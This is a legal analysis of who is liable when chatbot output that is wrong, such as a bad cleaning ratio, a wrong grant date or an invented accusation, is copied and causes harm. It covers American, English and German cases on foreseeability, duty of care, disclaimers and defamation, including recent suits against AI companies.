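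American courts can reach a harsher result through the "open and obvious" rule. In a case excerpted in CALI's textbook *Negligence*, an Illinois appeals court treated stepping in front of a moving train as a danger so obvious that the law expects people to avoid it without help. Chatbot advice often makes a danger less obvious. Winters alleges that ChatGPT reassured him hours before his emergency, and a company whose chatbot told a user not to worry would have difficulty arguing that the user should have seen the risk.

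### How broadly to describe the harm

Most of these answers depend on foreseeability, which depends on how one describes the harm. The table describes what happened to Dee in four ways, from broadest to narrowest.

| Description of the harm | Could the deployer have expected it? | Could Ben? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gets bad advice and comes to harm | Yes, every day | Yes |
| An over-strong cleaning mixture injures someone | Yes | Yes |
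| Someone uses a strong outdoor mixture in a closed room | Probably, since the answer itself warned against it | Yes, he had read the warning |
| A child in a nursery comes to harm from patio instructions after a volunteer cuts two words | Hardly ever | Yes, he was writing for a nursery |

Ben's column is the same in every row because he was close to the harm. The choice of description matters mainly to people far from it.

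*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) traces this problem through a century of American legal criticism. Clarence Morris, a law professor, observed in 1952 that in most disputed cases a detailed description makes an accident unforeseeable and a general one makes it foreseeable, and that judges have no rule for choosing between them. In *Palsgraf* (1928), railway staff helped a passenger with a parcel onto a moving train. The parcel contained fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman at the far end of the platform. Judge Cardozo described the events in detail and found for the railway, while the dissenting judge described them more generally, as carelessness that might injure people on a platform.

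*Garcia* is a modern example of the same manoeuvre. The lower court divided a seven-minute attack into three crimes and considered each separately, so the use of a stolen cab as a weapon looked too strange to foresee. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the lower court should have left the question to the jury.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, summarises two legal scholars' proposals for AI. Gabriel Weil wants judges to interpret foreseeability broadly and hold a developer liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if the particular harm was unexpected. Maarten Herbosch would ask whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees this test as a refinement of existing law, arguing that AI differs less from earlier products than many scholars assume.

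Both answers sensibly rule out the bottom row of the table, since a developer should not escape liability because nobody could have predicted this nursery and these two words. But neither settles how general the description of the risk can be. If "someone gets bad advice" is enough, foreseeability excludes almost nothing that a chatbot's mistakes might cause. Herbosch's "category" is a little firmer, although somebody still has to choose the category.

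In 1959 a carelessly moored ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, hit a second ship, and jammed with it against a drawbridge, damming the river and flooding properties for miles upstream. In *Kinsman Transit*, Judge Henry Friendly held the careless parties liable to the flooded owners. He thought it was enough that the damage was of the same general sort as the expected damage, came from the same forces, and fell on the same class of people.

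Dee's injury easily passes the first two of these comparisons, because it is a bodily injury caused by an over-strong chemical. The deployer would have to argue that nursery children are a different class of people from households with patios, which is not very convincing, since households contain children.

The lawyer can also narrow the question by stating precisely what the deployer did wrong. If the complaint is that it never tested the model on household chemicals, the relevant risk is injury from household chemicals, and Dee is plainly within it. A complaint that the model makes mistakes sets no clear limit on the risk. Part of the argument then becomes how to describe the carelessness, but the claimant has to commit to a description and prove it.

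Witt and Savige think courts cope with the problem mainly through conventions, or settled habits for particular kinds of case. For example, judges treat a rescuer coming to help as foreseeable without inquiry. They have no convention yet for text that strangers copy. Abungu would go further than Weil and Herbosch and relax the foreseeability requirement at the duty stage for AI agents that injure people. That would matter less in states that follow the Third Restatement, which already leaves foreseeability out of decisions about duty (Steenson 2023).

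### Is invented output a predictable engineering risk?

Showing that a chatbot's design produces a certain kind of error can make that error foreseeable. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that invented court cases result partly from a calculable process and are therefore a foreseeable engineering risk. If they are right, lawyers who file such cases could no longer call them an unimaginable accident.

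Restrepo and colleagues simplify a chatbot to a single component. Their model sorts text into neutral facts, correct law, unsettled questions and falsehoods, and gives each type a short list of numbers. It keeps a weighted average of everything in the conversation and always continues with the type that best matches this average, which it finds by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. In the worked example, a lawyer asks for a brief on an unsettled point. The model restates facts twice, produces six pieces of correct law, and then invents a case. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that the unsettled question destabilises the model, and that a lawyer who checked only the early paragraphs would relax at the wrong moment.

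The arithmetic does not support the first of these conclusions. Correct law has the numbers 0.8 and 0, and falsehood has 0.9 and 0.5, leaving out a third number that is always zero. Correct law matches itself with a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but falsehood matches correct law with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A conversation containing only correct law would therefore turn to falsehood immediately. The unsettled question delays the invented case. If the calculation is repeated without that question in the prompt, the invented case arrives after two pieces of correct law instead of six.

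Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that real models have many such components, and that their model always takes the best match, whereas chatbots normally pick words with some randomness. Their example shows that a system could switch abruptly from true to false text, but not that anyone can calculate when ChatGPT will do so.

The legal conclusion doesn't depend on the physics. Charlotin's database documents many invented cases, and AI companies warn that their products make mistakes, so no developer or lawyer can plausibly claim today that an invented answer was unimaginable. Ana would also struggle to claim this, because she knew she was using a chatbot.

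But this establishes only the top row of the table. It does not show that the developer could have prevented the error at a reasonable cost or should have expected Ben's edit. The model may have repeated the wrong ratio from a gardening forum rather than inventing it. And common knowledge about chatbots can't be held against Ben and Cara, who did not know that one was involved.

### Blaming the AI's own autonomy

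A developer might also argue that the AI itself was the intervening actor, because the system made its own decision and nobody at the company chose the output. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, warned in its response to the UKJT's draft that if an AI system's learning could break the chain of causation, injured people would face a "justice gap" because they would have nobody left to sue.

The final UKJT statement mostly removes the worry that an AI's autonomous act would break the chain of causation. It says developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for such acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A human criminal who breaks the chain can at least be sued, but an AI cannot, as Freshfields' summary implies when it contrasts the two situations.

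California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. The section expressly keeps defendants' other defences, so they can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people.

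The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, links the barred defence to the law of intervening causes. In its example, a company does not test its navigation software in construction zones, and a car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. Under the new section, the pedestrian wins by proving the flaws in design or testing, and the company cannot argue in its defence that the software decided to accelerate.

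It is unclear how much the bill changes in practice. Baker Botts, a law firm, writes that some AI developers had attempted the defence, but the Assembly's analysis describes it as untested in court and calls the bill "largely preemptive". Defendants had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

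TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and would remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The enacted text does neither, because a claimant must still prove everything the claim ordinarily requires, and a defendant can still raise user error as comparative fault. A developer can argue that no reasonable tester would have expected an output, but not that the output was the AI's own doing. The same expert might give evidence for both arguments, so judges will have to separate them, which may be difficult.

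If Dee's case arose in California, the section would stop the deployer from blaming the chatbot for the wrong ratio, but not from blaming Ben, who cut the warning, or the nursery, which never looked at the bottle.

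## To whom the giver of bad advice owes a duty

A deployer that cannot blame Ben or the nursery can still argue that it owed Dee no duty of care. If a judge agrees, the claim fails, however careless the deployer was. This defence works much better against people who lost money by relying on somebody's words than against people injured by bad advice.

Suppose the chatbot also gave Ana the wrong closing date for a childcare grant. Ana posted the date, Ben copied it into the nursery's calendar, and the nursery applied late and lost £5,000. Ana and Ben passed on the date just as they had the dilution ratio, but this error injured nobody.

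### Why money gets less protection

A wrong ratio can injure only people near the mixture, but a wrong date can cost every nursery that reads it money. Those losses have no natural limit, and the person who made the mistake may have earned a small fee or nothing. Judges also reason that people who risk money can protect themselves by paying for their own advice or insisting on a contract, but Dee could do neither. One person's financial loss is often another's gain. The grant that the nursery missed may have gone to another applicant, but nobody gained from Dee's injury.

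The point about numbers is weaker for chatbots, which can give the same dangerous ratio to thousands of people. But courts do not usually deny a duty because too many people might get hurt. A car maker owes a duty to everyone its cars may foreseeably injure, however many it sells.

### Beans, rubber and worthless shares

In 1918 a New York firm sold 905 bags of beans and hired public weighers to certify the weight and send the buyers a copy. The weighers overstated the weight by 11,854 pounds, and the buyers overpaid by $1,261.26. The buyers had no contract with the weighers, but Cardozo (1922), in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, held that the weighers owed them a duty because the buyers' use of the certificate was the "end and aim of the transaction".

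Nine years later the same judge refused to go further. Accountants hired by a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of over $1 million. In fact the company was insolvent, and an employee had added about $700,000 of invented sales to its books. The accountants supplied 32 numbered copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, saw a copy, lent Stern money and lost it. Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, held that Ultramares could not sue the accountants for negligence, because otherwise one slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

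The weighers had prepared their certificate for one known buyer, but the accountants had prepared theirs for Stern to use as it liked. New York law still requires a close link between the adviser and the person who relies on the advice. In 1992 the state's highest court held that a lender could not create a duty by making one unsolicited phone call to the auditor.

According to the casebook chapter *Economic Harm*, almost half the states follow a middle course, section 552 of the Second Restatement. Under that section, people who carelessly give false information to guide others in business can be liable if they give it in the course of business or in a deal in which they have a financial interest. They are liable only for money lost by a limited group of people whom they mean to guide, or to whom they know the recipient will pass the information, and only if the loss comes from the kind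 of transaction they had in mind.

An adviser can owe a duty to a reader whose name it doesn't know. If a client says that it will show an audit to a bank to borrow $50,000, without saying which bank, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan. If the client names Bank B and then borrows from Bank A, the auditor owes Bank A no duty. An official comment adds that knowing of "the ever-present possibility of repetition to anyone" is not enough to create a duty, and a chatbot company is in much the same position when its users pass text on.

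Courts have applied the section strictly. In *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), which the same chapter reprints, an investor paid $34 million in cash and shares for about a third of a company that later went bankrupt. The auditor had learned of the deal only days before it closed, and the Massachusetts court found no duty. In the Iowa case *Pahre v. Auditor of State*, Larson (1988) rejected a claim by a corporation that guaranteed investors' savings. The accountant knew that his reports were going to a state official, but not that the guarantor would also rely on them. The guarantor did not exist for most of the years in which he prepared the reports.

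New Jersey chose a wider rule. The Rosenblum family sold its catalogue showrooms for shares in Giant Stores, a retailer whose accounts overstated its assets. The shares became worthless. Schreiber (1983), in *Rosenblum v. Adler*, held that the auditor owed a duty to everyone it should reasonably have foreseen would receive the accounts from Giant for a proper business purpose. Manufacturers already answered to foreseeable users of their products, and Schreiber saw no reason to treat auditors differently. In *The Privity Law* (1995), the New Jersey Legislature largely reversed this for accountants. Somebody other than the client can now sue only if the accountant knew who they were and what transaction they had in mind, and acknowledged that they were relying on the work. (The wider rule has supporters again in the debate over AI.)

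Even the 1983 rule required the claimant to have received the accounts from the audited company. In a 1988 North Carolina case, a steel supplier had taken a customer's net worth from a credit report that named the audit as its source. The court dismissed the claim because the supplier had never relied on the audit itself, and a single figure means little without the qualifications and footnotes around it. The nursery's calendar similarly gave only a date, without any qualifications.

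### The English cases

English law reached a similar position through different reasoning. In *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked the client's bank, which gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The agency relied on it and lost £17,000. Until then, someone who lost only money through careless words generally had no remedy without a contract. The House of Lords held that a duty could arise if the speaker had assumed responsibility for the statement, but the agency still lost because the client's bank had disclaimed responsibility.

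In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical manufacturer, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had really lost over £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because the law requires audits to help shareholders supervise the directors, not to advise them on buying more shares. For a duty to arise, the adviser must know that the statement will reach the claimant, or a class that includes the claimant, in connection with a particular kind of transaction.

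The English case most like a chain of reuse is *Playboy Club London v Banca Nazionale del Lavoro* (2018). A casino had an associated company ask a bank for a credit reference for a gambler, so that the bank would not learn about the gambling. The bank carelessly vouched for him, and the casino lost about £800,000. The Supreme Court held that the bank owed the casino no duty, because it had no reason to know that the company was asking on anyone else's behalf.

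Here is how the nursery would fare if it sued the deployer for the lost grant.

| Rule | Who can sue over lost money | The nursery's claim |
|---|---|---|
| New York, after *Ultramares* | A known reader whose reliance the adviser has acknowledged by its conduct | Fails |
| Section 552 | One of a limited group that the adviser meant to guide, or knew would receive the advice | Fails, unless Ana's prompt gave the deployer that knowledge |
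| *Rosenblum*, before the 1995 act | A foreseeable reader who got the document from the client for a proper business purpose | Probably fails, because the date came from Ben and not from Ana |
| *Caparo* | A reader whom the adviser knew about, at least as one of a class, using the advice for a known purpose | Fails, with the same exception as section 552 |

### When the advice injures someone

Section 311 of the Second Restatement covers careless false information that leads to physical harm, and it does not restrict liability to a limited group. The speaker is liable for harm to the person who receives the information and reasonably acts on it, and to third persons whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger. The speaker can be careless in checking the facts or in communicating them.

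Under this section, the injured person need not have read the bad advice. The California Supreme Court relied on the section in *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), where former employers had written glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct. A pupil at his next school alleged that he assaulted her. She had never seen the references, but the court allowed her claim to proceed because the school had relied on them. Dee is in the same position with the handbook.

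Schreiber's opinion collects older cases in which careless words about products led to injury. A supplier wrongly told an employer that a hook was fit for tree trimmers' safety belts, and the hook broke. The directions for an ointment did not mention that its vapour could catch fire. In a New York case of 1852, a druggist labelled a poison as a harmless medicine. None of the injured people needed a contract with the defendant to sue. But those defendants had supplied the dangerous product as well as the words about it, whereas the chatbot company did not sell Ana the concentrate.

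In the English case *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed with a passenger on board. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty, although the inspector had supplied only words and had never dealt with the passenger.

The main authority for the deployer is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The federal appeals court in California held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books unless it takes one on. It saw no need for a warning that the publisher had not checked the contents, since publishers do not guarantee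 them. It was also concerned about the cost to free speech. (It separately rejected a claim that the book was a defective product.)

The decision in *Winter* depended on how little the publisher had to do with the text. If the decision had protected everyone who gives dangerous advice, section 311 would apply to very little. It did not settle whether the two authors would have been liable, and an author is a more natural comparison than a publisher for a company whose own system composed the answer.

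### The company behind the chatbot

The simplest case is a business that uses a chatbot to deal with its customers. Slaughter and May report the UKJT's view that such a business may be representing that it has authorised the information on its website, including information from its chatbot. A court would then probably treat the chatbot's statements as made by the business or on its behalf.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early example. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him that he could travel first and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. The New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* notes the airline's argument that the chatbot had operated autonomously. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for all the information on its website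 and awarded about C$650. Another page on the site gave the correct rule, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one page against another.

Jasper Wong, writing in *Counsel*, a magazine for English barristers, thinks this is the only decision directly on the point and notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty it found. The decision binds no court in England or the United States. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that no English authority settles whether an AI can make a statement on a person's behalf. Moffatt was also the airline's customer and the first user. The airline would have had a much better defence if he had posted the advice on a travel forum and a stranger had lost money by following it.

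A company that offers a general chatbot is not using it to tell its own customers about its business. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the UKJT thinks the developer of a model or application is unlikely to be "making a statement" to the chatbot's users. A provider is less likely to be held responsible for a particular sentence if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and makes plain that it does not review it. It may still imply something about how well it has built and tested the tool. Ana could rely on that, but the nursery never dealt with the provider.

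The nursery would have a stronger claim if Ana had typed "write a notice telling the nursery on Mill Lane when the grant closes". But liability under section 552 depends on what the adviser knew. Probably no human at the company read the prompt, so it is hard to say whether the company knew its contents. The court in *Nycal* warned that its rule would not protect "wilful ignorance", so a company could not safely rely on having arranged not to look at prompts. The UKJT's approach to deceit does not require a person to have reviewed each output, as long as people were sufficiently involved in setting its parameters or aims. If courts treated knowledge similarly, the prompt might be enough. But they might equally decide that a company handling millions of prompts knows none of them in the sense that section 552 requires.

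In England, the deployer's main argument against liability for Dee's injury would be that general models have too many uses for anyone to foresee them all. The UKJT accepts that the developer of such a model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses. But people often ask chatbots about household chemicals, so this use is not obscure. Unlike the developer of a general model, the taskforce says, the developer of a tool built to help radiologists read scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, dangerous and hard for a radiologist to spot. A wrong ratio would have been at least as hard for Ana to spot, although the correct one was printed on the bottle.

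A&O Shearman is surprised by the taskforce's suggestion that a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has released updates to address safety risks, which seems to penalise careful developers. The firm doubts that this will discourage updates much, because a company that leaves a known danger alone risks breaching any duty it already has.

In the United States, the deployer would cite *Winter* and point out that it cannot check every answer. But it can test how its model handles common questions about chemicals, which is a far smaller job than verifying every book on a publisher's list. The wording of section 311 may help the deployer more. The section covers someone who receives false information and acts on it, but Ana, who received the ratio, only posted it, and Cara mixed the chemicals. A judge could treat passing the text on as an action taken in reliance on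 it, and ask whether the deployer should have expected that action to endanger others. That reading makes sense where people copy instructions so readily, but it strains the section's wording. The deployer's duty to Ana is therefore fairly secure, and its duty to Dee is arguable.

### A forwarder who names the AI

Suppose Ana had begun her message with "I asked a chatbot, and this is what it said". On the UKJT's view, she would probably not be responsible for the ratio's accuracy, provided that she had no knowledge or belief about it. That seems right, because she would be truthfully reporting the chatbot's answer, and her neighbours would know where it came from and could decide whether to check it.

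The words about knowledge and belief limit this protection. If Ana adds "that's what I always use", she is vouching for the ratio herself. If she has noticed that the label gives a different ratio, naming the chatbot does not excuse her for not mentioning it.

Naming the source also doesn't remove a duty that exists for some other reason. A nursery that gives its volunteers a page headed "from a chatbot" still has to take reasonable care of the children, and as an employer it owes its staff a safe system of work. The UKJT thinks a professional who fails to tell a client about using AI may be in breach of duty. But telling the client is not enough, because the client is also paying for somebody to check the output.

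If Ben removed the label, Ana would have a good defence, and Ben and the nursery would be responsible for presenting the text as reliable.

### A forwarder who presents the text as their own

Ana named no source, but she would still very probably owe the nursery nothing for the missed grant. Section 552 does not apply to her, because she was not acting in the course of business and had no financial interest in the answer. Cardozo made a similar allowance in *Glanzer* for a casual reply given "in mere friendliness or courtesy".

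English courts are slightly more willing to hold friends liable for bad advice. In *Chaudhry v Prabhakar* (1988), a woman asked a friend who knew something about cars to find her one that had not been in an accident. He recommended a car whose bonnet had plainly been crumpled and straightened, and it turned out to be unroadworthy. The Court of Appeal held him liable even though he had charged nothing. However, his lawyer had conceded that he owed her a duty, and one of the judges doubted the concession. The friend had also agreed to find a car for a particular person, whereas Ana had only posted a message to a group.

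People who edit and pass on text in the course of business face a greater risk of liability. In *Petrillo v. Bachenberg* (1995), a lawyer for a land seller combined pages from two reports on whether the soil drained well enough for building. The combined pages suggested that the land had passed two of seven tests, when it had passed only two of 30. An estate agent gave them to a buyer, who relied on them. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the lawyer owed the buyer a duty because he should have foreseen that a buyer would rely on the pages. Each page was genuine, but together they were misleading because of what he left out. If Ben had been a paid consultant and had shortened a chatbot's summary of the grant rules in that way, *Petrillo* would be a strong precedent against him.

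When the text concerns safety, a forwarder can owe a duty without being paid. According to its official comments, section 311 applies most readily to people whose business is giving safety information, but it also covers others who give it in the course of an activity that serves their own interests. Ana's tip to her neighbours barely falls within that rule, if at all. Ben's case is clearer because he was writing instructions for volunteers who would follow them around small children. A court would probably find that he owed those children a duty whether or not he was paid.

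Someone who pretends to have checked the text takes a much bigger risk, because the limits on who can sue for carelessness do not protect someone who commits fraud. Suppose Ana had written "I've compared this with the label" when she hadn't. Cardozo wrote in *Ultramares* that fraud includes "the pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none". He rejected the negligence claim against the accountants but sent the fraud claim back for trial. In England, the UKJT thinks a person could be liable in deceit for AI-generated statements if they were reckless about whether the statements were true. A claimant would still have to show that Ana intended people to act on what she wrote, which isn't difficult for a cleaning tip.

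### Disclaimers, and readers who never saw them

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, and their terms of use go further. A disclaimer defeated the whole claim in *Hedley Byrne*, but later law has limited what disclaimers can do. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a house for a mortgage lender, which gave the buyer a copy of the valuation. He had missed a badly supported chimney, which later collapsed. The House of Lords held that he owed the buyer a duty despite the disclaimer in the paperwork, because it was unreasonable in an ordinary house purchase. English legislation also prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. That rule does not apply to Ana, who is a private person.

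Wong doubts that a general disclaimer would settle the matter for chatbots either. He argues that it would be odd if someone who charged for detailed legal or medical advice could eliminate their duty with a general notice. He expects courts to look at all the provider's representations about the chatbot, including its marketing. A company that advertises an "intelligent assistant" may be held to that description. The argument is strongest for users who pay, and a court might expect less of a free service.

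The disclaimer cannot bind a reader like Cara as a contract term, because she never agreed to it. A disclaimer can also work as a notice not to rely on the text, but only if it reaches the reader. In *Hedley Byrne* the reference reached the agency through its own bank with the condition attached. Schreiber likewise suggested that auditors could state in their certificates who was entitled to rely on them. The notice beside Ana's conversation was not part of the answer she copied, so Cara never saw it. Warnings about defamatory answers raise different issues.

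A notice can still help the deployer against the nursery's claim for the lost grant, even if the nursery never saw it. In English law, liability for financial loss caused by careless words depends largely on whether the speaker assumed responsibility. It would be strange if a company that had expressly refused responsibility to Ana had accepted it towards a nursery it had never heard of. The nursery would probably lose even without the notice.

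The deployer owes Dee a duty because it should have expected the advice to endanger people, whether or not it accepted responsibility. A notice that Cara never saw does not make her reliance on the handbook unreasonable, and it is even less of a reason to hold Dee responsible for her own injury. The deployer could argue that it took reasonable care partly by displaying the notice, but that argument would be weak if the deployer also provided a button that copied the answer without the notice.

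## False statements about people that are repeated

Suppose Ana asks the chatbot about Eli, a local cleaner she is thinking of hiring, instead of about a patio. The chatbot answers that he poisoned a child at a nursery in 2019. Eli has never harmed anyone. Ana pastes the answer into her neighbourhood group, and several of his customers stop hiring him.

Eli never relied on the answer, so the limits on who can sue over careless advice do not affect him. His claim is for defamation, and his injury is the damage to his reputation. In the United States, he must usually prove fault and show that someone communicated the false accusation to another person. For a private person like Eli, fault generally means carelessness. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite.

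### Repeating an accusation

Lawyers call it "publication" when an accusation is communicated to someone other than the person it is about, even if that is only one friend. If Eli looks himself up and is the only person who reads the accusation, nobody has published it, because his reputation depends on what others think.

Anyone who repeats the accusation publishes it again and is responsible for it, and naming the source is no defence. *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cites the Second Restatement for the rule that people are liable even if they say they don't believe what they repeat. So Ana could be liable if she wrote "a chatbot says this about Eli, but I doubt it". Saying she had doubts would probably have protected her when she passed on a dilution ratio, because her neighbours could have checked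 it against the label. They can't check the accusation against Eli that way, and some would avoid him just in case.

The exceptions are narrow. People may accurately report accusations made in government proceedings, and some American courts protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. People may also pass a rumour to a friend, relative or employer whom it concerns. Ana could probably warn a sister who was about to give Eli her house keys, but telling the whole neighbourhood would be harder to defend.

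Under section 576 of the Second Restatement, the original publisher of a defamatory statement is also liable for harm from its repetition if the repeater was privileged to repeat it, the publisher authorised or intended the repetition, or the repetition was reasonably to be expected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies* quotes an official comment that courts should consider the "known tendency of human beings to repeat discreditable statements". Courts in Iowa, California and the District of Columbia have accepted liability for foreseeable repetition. According to the post, this is the majority view, although some states seem to reject it.

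Under the Restatement, the constant possibility that financial advice will be repeated is not enough to create a duty. In defamation, the likelihood of repetition counts against the first speaker, and people are likely to repeat a false accusation about a named neighbour. An AI company therefore faces more legal risk from defamation than from financial advice.

English law reaches a similar result. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), Victoria Beckham had told customers in a shop that an autograph of her husband's was a fake, and newspapers reported it. The Court of Appeal allowed the shop's owners to claim for the damage done by the press coverage if they could show that she should have recognised a significant risk of that damage.

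### Rulings on AI output

The main cases have reached very different stages.

| Case | Court | Latest known stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Georgia Superior Court | Summary judgment, 19 May 2025 | OpenAI won |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Delaware Superior Court | Motion to dismiss, 24 July 2026 | The claim continues |
| *Keene v. Google* | Federal court in northern Illinois | Amended complaint, 14 October 2026 | Part of the claim continues |
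| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | Minnesota | No ruling on the merits by the end of 2025 | Undecided |
| Case 26 O 869/26 | Munich Regional Court I | Interim injunction, 28 May 2026 | Two publishers mostly won |

Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website on the same subject, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not open the link he supplied. He soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

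The court ended the case for several reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text for fact, and Riehl had not believed it. Walters had not proved fault and had suffered no loss that the court could compensate. He argued that OpenAI was reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. The court wanted evidence that somebody at the company could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, which the first victim of an invented accusation will rarely have.

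*Walters* would have been a different case if Riehl had pasted the summary into an article, because his readers would have seen the accusation without ChatGPT's warnings and without the original lawsuit to compare it with. Eli can therefore infer little from the decision about Ana's neighbours, who saw only what she pasted.

Disclaimers raise a similar doubt. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that in the Illinois case the company argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because of their disclaimers. The Volokh Conspiracy answers that a newspaper cannot escape libel suits by printing a general front-page warning that it sometimes gets things wrong. A user who agrees to a disclaimer also cannot waive the rights of the person libelled. That seems right as a general rule, and *Walters* does not really contradict it, since Riehl had much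 more specific reasons for doubt than a standard notice.

### What *Starbuck* requires on publication

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

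To show that the statements had been published, Starbuck alleged that they had reached his children and colleagues, and that two strangers had approached him about similar ones. He also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the AI about that figure while insisting that it constantly lied about him.

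At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the claim could succeed, and the judge must draw reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour. Adams therefore accepted that the AI might track its users and that the number it gave might be correct. She held that Starbuck did not have to name the recipients or describe how each came to read the statements, because otherwise nobody could sue over a mass publication. Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require proof that any recipient believed the statement. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers because nothing before her showed which users had seen them.

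Google's objection will be much stronger at trial. A chatbot does not normally have access to a company's usage records, so the precise figure is probably invented too. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two strangers would eventually have to be named and questioned. Google's logs would be the best evidence.

If the logs are gone, repeated tests could help show whether anyone saw the accusation against Eli. Suppose it appears in 2% of answers to questions about him, and 200 people have asked. If the answers vary independently, the chance that none of the 200 saw it is about 1.8% (0.98^200). That would be good evidence that the accusation was published to somebody, but it would not show who read it or whether they acted on it. Eli has better evidence because Ana's message contains the exact words and the group's membership list shows who could have read them.

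In *Starbuck*, the judge did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it can. The judge let Starbuck look for evidence but did not find that Google libelled anyone.

### Customers who cancelled

In *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company alleges that an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement, and it wants more than $100 million.

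Wolf River's suit fills gaps in the *Walters* and *Starbuck* claims. Walters could not show any loss, and Starbuck's ruling rested on emotional distress, which a company cannot feel. If a customer confirms that they cancelled because of the Overview, that would establish publication, belief and loss. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private business rather than a public figure, it may also need to prove only carelessness. To prove its total loss, Wolf River will still have to show how many of the missing customers saw the Overview and would otherwise have signed.

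### The Munich judgment

The German case concerns two related publishing companies. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one company's name together with the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview that began "Yes", described subscription traps and other dishonest practices, and linked the publishers to businesses they had no connection with. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

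Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses the term "entity conflation" for errors in which an AI answer attaches facts to the wrong person, though each fact may be true of someone else.

LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop publishing most of the statements or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements because the AI had organised the material in its own words and under its own headings, and had made claims that were not in any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could at least compare an Overview with its sources. Google therefore lost the special protection that German courts give to ordinary search results.

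Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. German law already applies that principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headlines. The court added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

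The judges also worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google were not responsible, because the owners of the linked websites had never made the accusations.

The court refused two of the requests. One was about cooperation with a debt-collection firm. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it true. The other was about a conclusion that readers might have drawn for themselves.

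*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary. The theory is persuasive on these facts, because a summary that adds an accusation is no longer a summary. But the ruling is only an interim injunction, a kind of order that does not require fault, and the court did not decide whether Google would have to pay damages. Google said in June that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), and no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December.

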